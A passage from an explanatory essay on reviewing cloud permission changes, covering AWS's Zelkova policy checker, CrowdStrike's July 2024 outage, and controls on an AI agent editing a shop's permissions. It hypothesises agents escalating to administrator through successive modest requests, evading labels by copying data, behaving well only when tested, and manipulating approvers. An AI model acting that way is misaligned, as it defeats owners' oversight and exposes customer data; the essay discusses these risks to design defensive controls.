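There is much less evidence about the effect on breaches, because the adoption figures only count settings and nobody seems to have measured how many thefts the new defaults prevented. Tafani-Dereeper reports that public buckets were still leaking medical and financial records in 2025, and that adoption of public access blocks had levelled off. The 2023 default also doesn't cover buckets that existed before it. Both defaults have probably prevented many exposures, because each removes a step that an attacker or a careless employee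 used to rely on, but this is an inference from how they work.

### How a program compares two policies

To block public access automatically, AWS needs a program that can tell whether a policy is public, which can be difficult. AWS's *Understanding S3 Block Public Access* describes a policy that admits only a user called Alice who is in the finance department, has passed a second login check and connects from one particular private address. AWS counts this policy as public because any stranger can create a user called Alice in their own account and arrange to meet the other conditions. Another policy lets everyone in and then refuses anyone outside the company, which makes it private.

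*Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, 2018) describes Zelkova, a program AWS uses to work out what a policy allows. A program that only searched the text for the word "everyone" would raise a false alarm about the second policy, and one that approved any policy with enough restrictions would wrongly approve the first.

Zelkova turns each policy into a logical formula that is true if the policy allows a request and false if it doesn't. To be allowed, a request has to match at least one line that allows it and no line that denies it.

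Suppose the shop keeps its invoices and its payroll in one bucket, with this two-line policy:

1. Allow the web server to read the invoices.
2. Allow the accountant to read the invoices and the payroll.

An agent replaces it with two other lines:

1. Allow anyone to read any file in the bucket.
2. Deny the web server the payroll.

If p is the person or program making the request and r is the file, the formulas are:

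- Old: (p = server AND r = invoices) OR (p = accountant AND (r = invoices OR r = payroll))
- New: (r = any file in the bucket) AND NOT (p = server AND r = payroll)

The next step is to look for a request that makes the new formula true and the old one false. One example is a stranger asking for the payroll. The new policy allows this because its second line stops only the web server, while the old policy refused it because it had no rule about strangers. One such request is enough to prove that the new policy allows something the old one refused. A hurried reviewer might have seen "deny" next to "payroll" and assumed the change was safe.

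Zelkova then searches for a request that the old policy allows but the new one denies. It finds none, because the server can still read the invoices and the accountant can still read both files. The new policy is therefore more permissive. If both searches had found a request, the policies would be incomparable, and if neither had, they would be equivalent.

With three people and two files, anyone could check all six requests by hand. Real policies contain name patterns, network addresses and dates, so there are far too many possible requests to list. Zelkova passes the formulas to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that none exist. When the solver finds no newly allowed request, the result covers every possible request, not just a sample.

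Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of questions in under 160 milliseconds, and that Amazon's services used it between a few million and tens of millions of times a day. That is fast enough to check every edit. In 2018 Zelkova did not yet show users the request it had found, but AWS now has a tool that it says can preview public and cross-account access before a change takes effect.

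An owner can also compare a policy with a fixed limit instead of with its previous version. In an example from the paper, a university wants a department's files to be readable only from its own network. The administrator writes that limit as a policy, and Zelkova checks whether a proposed policy allows anything beyond it.

### What the comparison cannot see

The formulas contain the names of files but not their contents. If the shop's agent made a bucket of product photographs public, Zelkova would return the same result as for the payroll. *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control* (2024) explains that AWS designed its public access check to need no extra information from the customer, so that one click would turn it on. Without that information, the check can't identify which buckets matter.

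A policy can also expose data too widely without being public. AWS gives the example of a policy open to everyone in one organisation, which may mean hundreds of thousands of users and roles. The check allows this because the owner presumably trusts the organisation. Capital One's firewall role also belonged to the bank, so a check for public access would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the role's old and new permissions could have flagged the edit that let it read customer files, if there was one. It could not have flagged a mistake in the settings of ModSecurity, the firewall program.

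Flagging every edit that grants more access would produce too many flags. At the 24% rate Barrak and colleagues estimated, a reviewer would have to look at 2,400 of every 10,000 changes, most of them routine.

The owner can reduce this number by labelling the buckets, roles and tables that hold customer records, passwords or payroll data. The program then flags only changes that give someone new access to labelled data or to the public internet. If that leaves 200 of the 10,000, a person can review each one carefully. Creating the labels and keeping them up to date takes work, but they show where the sensitive data is, which the firewall settings at Capital One did not.

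### CrowdStrike's lighter release path

A company can have good checks and still apply them to the wrong changes, as the US security company CrowdStrike did on 19 July 2024. An update to its Falcon software, which monitors customers' computers for signs of an attack, crashed Windows machines around the world. The update gave no outsider access, so it was not a security misconfiguration, but it shows what can happen when a company treats a decisive change as routine.

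CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways the company released changes. In one, used for new program code, CrowdStrike ran automated and manual tests, installed the code on its own machines, offered it to early adopters and then released it to everyone. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

Updates to the patterns that Falcon looks for went through fewer checks. CrowdStrike stress-tested each new type of pattern once. After that, a program called the Content Validator checked each update of that type, and CrowdStrike sent it to customers without a staged release. The company treated these updates as configuration data and wanted them to reach customers quickly because attackers change their methods quickly.

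The fault dated from February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a new type of pattern had 21 fields, but the code on customers' machines supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because the tests and the first four updates accepted any value in the last field, so the software never tried to read the missing value.

One of the two patterns released on 19 July required a particular value in field 21. The validator was also written to expect 21 values, so it approved the pattern. On customers' machines, the software tried to read a value past the end of the list. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where such an error can stop the whole computer instead of one program.

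The update went out at 04:09 UTC, and CrowdStrike withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update had affected 8.5 million Windows devices, under 1% of all Windows devices, which averages about 109,000 a minute over those 78 minutes. The withdrawal protected machines that had not yet received the update, but it did not repair the others. Microsoft published instructions for fixing them by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of Falcon installations on Windows to be online again.

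CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to correct the update. That delay is short by most standards, but it was too long because one decision had sent the update to millions of machines at once. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of those machines first and waited for reports, the update would have crashed about 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million.

CrowdStrike sorted changes by file type. The update was not code, as the company's reports point out, but the kernel component that read it could crash a computer just as new code could. The company also said it released the update because it trusted the validator and the earlier successful updates. Those updates were weak evidence because none had used field 21.

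CrowdStrike afterwards kept the faster path but added tests for every field. It now releases each update to successively larger groups of machines, pausing after each one, and customers can choose when and where to install updates. The pauses leave some machines without the newest protection for a while, but that is worth accepting to avoid another outage of this size.

### Permissions and deployment context for AI agents

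An owner deciding what to let an agent change can start with where it works and what it can reach. In a report on loss of control over AI systems, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend looking at three things: the deployment context (the system's task and surroundings), its affordances (the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world), and its permissions (what it may do with them). They focus on these because researchers still understand too little about how an AI system's own abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control.

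Stix and colleagues suggest asking whether each context is high-stakes and whether a failure could spread to connected systems. Their examples of high-stakes contexts include critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. These questions would have been useful at Change Healthcare, where an old server led to a nationwide outage. But an online shop would probably not count as high-stakes, even though losing its invoices could ruin the owner. The context indicates how much care an owner should take overall, but most edits are harmless even in a high-stakes organisation, so the owner still has to sort the individual changes.

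*Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security* (Pistillo, Faraone and Herman, 2026) proposes a way to decide which permissions to remove from an AI system. An organisation gives the system test questions that resemble its real work, collects the wrong answers, and identifies the permissions the system would need to act on them. It then removes the permissions that aren't needed to act on the right answers.

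Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an assistant at an intelligence agency that has to summarise handwritten notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification mark, and the analyst asking for the summary has a lower clearance. In the wrong answers, the assistant marks the lines itself without telling anyone, or includes unmarked lines in the summary. In the right answer, it suggests markings for a person to confirm and leaves the unmarked lines out of the summary. Pistillo and colleagues remove two of the ten permissions they list, editing the notes and summarising unmarked lines. This prevents the assistant from carrying out any of the wrong answers but still lets it carry out the right one.

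The same reasoning applies to the shop's agent. Suppose customers can't open their invoices because the web server lacks permission to read them. The agent should let the server's role read the invoice bucket, but it might instead make the bucket public or let the role read every bucket. Making the bucket public requires permission to change its public access settings. The correct repair doesn't need that permission, so the owner can remove it. But the correct repair does need permission to edit the server's role, which would also let the agent give the role access to every bucket. If the owner can't limit which buckets the agent may add, someone has to approve the edit.

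Pistillo and colleagues illustrate their method with one invented question and do not report testing it on any AI system. They acknowledge that a system may notice it is being evaluated. A hostile agent could answer every test question correctly and misuse its permissions later, so the method is better at limiting mistakes than sabotage. However, if the owner removes a permission because an agent made a mistake, a hostile agent cannot use that permission either.

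### Refusing, approving or delaying a change

The strictest option is to narrow the agent's permissions so that it can't make the change at all. This suits changes that the owner never or almost never needs. Separate approval suits changes that are sometimes necessary but could be disastrous. Someone other than the agent should give the approval, and the agent's role should not be able to apply the change without it.

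A delay gives people time to cancel a change before it does harm, but it achieves nothing if nobody looks during that time. Some faults also appear only once a change is live, as CrowdStrike's did, and then a gradual release is more useful than a delay. For the shop, the treatments might look like this:

| Change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make the invoice bucket public | Refuse | The shop never needs this |
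| Give the agent's own role more permissions, or turn off logging | Refuse, and leave it to a person | It could weaken every later check |
| Let another role read customer records | Approve first | Sometimes necessary, but nobody can undo a theft |
| Update the software on all forty servers | Start with one server and wait | A fault will probably show on the first |
| Remove an unused permission | Apply at once and sample later | Someone can restore it if a program fails |
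| Add a photograph to the public product page | Apply at once and sample later | Little harm possible |

Changes that reduce access can usually go ahead without approval, so an agent can close an exposed bucket immediately. One exception is removing the logging service's permission to write its files. A solver would correctly classify the new policy as less permissive, but the owner would no longer see what the agent was doing.

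Stix and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. An approver who reads only the agent's explanation is vulnerable to this manipulation. It would be safer to have a program that the agent can't edit work out what the change newly allows, and show the approver that result, such as "a stranger can read the payroll".

### When two harmless changes combine

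A series of changes can be dangerous even if each one is harmless when it is made. Suppose the agent's role starts with few permissions, and the account contains an administrator role that can do anything. In March, the agent asks for permission to start new servers so it can run tests. In April, it asks for permission to attach existing roles to new servers so a test server can read sample invoices.

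With only the first permission, the agent can start a server, but the server has no role and can't open anything. With only the second, the agent has no new server to attach a role to. With both, it can start a server, attach the administrator role and run commands there as an administrator. Tafani-Dereeper describes a ready-made set of AWS permissions that allows this, although its name suggests it only gives access to Amazon's software marketplace.

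A reviewer who looks only at what each edit adds will find two modest permissions with plausible reasons. The best solution is to check the whole account as it would be after the edit, to see whether any series of permitted steps would let the agent's role obtain administrator rights. No such series exists after the March edit, but the April edit would create one, so the check stops the April edit. If the agent had requested the permissions in the opposite order, the check would have stopped the server permission instead.

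Checking the state after each edit against a fixed limit takes less work than looking for dangerous combinations of edits. Among 1,000 edits there are 499,500 possible pairs, and many more groups of three, but only 1,000 resulting states. A fixed limit also catches an agent that adds one permission a day, because the first permission beyond the limit a person approved in advance will fail the check.

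However, according to *Cloud resource protection via automated security property reasoning*, the program often has to analyse relationships between resources in several cloud services to prevent this kind of escalation. Someone also has to think of the dangerous state beforehand. CrowdStrike's validator missed the dangerous combination of a fault in February and an update in July.

Checking the whole state can also find dangerous settings that no recent edit caused. Change Healthcare's old portal may have had such a setting.

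Combinations of weaknesses are becoming a more urgent problem because attackers are also using AI to look for them. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) reports that autonomous agents can now carry out intrusions lasting several days by linking ordinary weaknesses, such as an exposed metadata service and an overly broad role. It recommends additional protections such as data perimeters, which are rules that accept credentials only from expected accounts or networks. A strict perimeter could have stopped Thompson from using the firewall's credentials on her own computer. In 2026, 55% of organisations in Datadog's sample had some form of data perimeter, up from 40% a year earlier, but only 2.3% used organisation-wide service control policies to implement one.

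### Tired reviewers and slow approvals

People who approve hundreds of harmless changes may stop reading them carefully. Suppose ten of 10,000 changes are decisive, and the program sends 2,400 to a reviewer, including all ten. About one in every 240 changes the reviewer sees is then decisive. If better labels reduce the 2,400 to 200 and still include all ten, the rate rises to one in 20, and the reviewer has more reason to expect a problem.

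It is unclear how quickly reviewers' attention falls when they check cloud settings, so the right number of approvals is partly guesswork. The safest response is to rely less on attention by having the system always refuse certain changes, so that a tired reviewer can't approve them by mistake. AWS likewise describes human review as stronger when automated limits support it.

Approval also takes time. At 50 edits a week, reviewing every edit that broadens permissions would mean about 12 reviews, or two hours at ten minutes each. The narrower rule would require only one review, or ten minutes. The delay may be a bigger problem than the reviewer's time, for example if customers can't open their invoices until the reviewer returns from lunch. A second person could approve urgent changes, but the shop shouldn't let the agent skip the check by declaring its own change urgent.

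Suppose each approval costs $100, including the delay, and a theft of the invoices would cost $2 million. Approval is worth its cost if it prevents such a theft more than once in 20,000 flagged changes. With $270 million at stake, the threshold is once in 2.7 million. By these estimates, which leave out the work of setting up the labels and rules, a company can afford many unnecessary approvals for changes that might be decisive. A $100 approval would be wasteful for a change that could lose at most $50.

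Human approval becomes impractical when a tool makes a great many changes. If each of Lovable's 100,000 new applications a day needed just one security decision, and a person spent ten minutes reviewing each of 2% of those decisions, the company would need about 42 people reviewing for eight hours every day. Safer defaults, such as Supabase's rule that new tables stay closed until someone grants access, work better at this scale.

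### Errors in the sorting

The program that sorts the changes will sometimes be wrong. A false alarm gives the owner one more change to approve, but if the program misses a decisive change, the owner may lose everything that change exposes. Unclear cases should therefore go to a person. Zelkova returns "unknown" if the solver runs out of time or is given something it can't handle, and the owner should require approval for any change that gets that result.

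Sampling the changes that passed can find common sorting errors but is unlikely to find rare ones. To be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 passed changes is decisive, a reviewer would have to examine about 30,000 at random and find no decisive ones. At 50 edits a week, the shop would take more than 11 years to make that many changes. The owner can test the program much more quickly by submitting known mistakes, such as a policy that lets any Alice in, and checking that it flags them. This is similar to CrowdStrike's later decision to test every field with a specific value.

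Tests based on known mistakes still miss mistakes that nobody has thought of, and a hostile agent has a reason to look for those. It could also avoid the check by copying invoices into an unlabelled bucket or removing the label from the original. The owner should therefore keep the labels and the sorting rules outside the agent's permissions, and treat copies of labelled files as labelled.

The best protection against a missed change is to limit what it can expose. An owner can split customer records between buckets so that no single role can read them all, and delete records that the business no longer needs. Capital One's tokens limited its loss in this way. If the shop deletes invoices after seven years, or keeps customers' addresses separately, a wrong decision by the sorting program will expose fewer people or less about each one.
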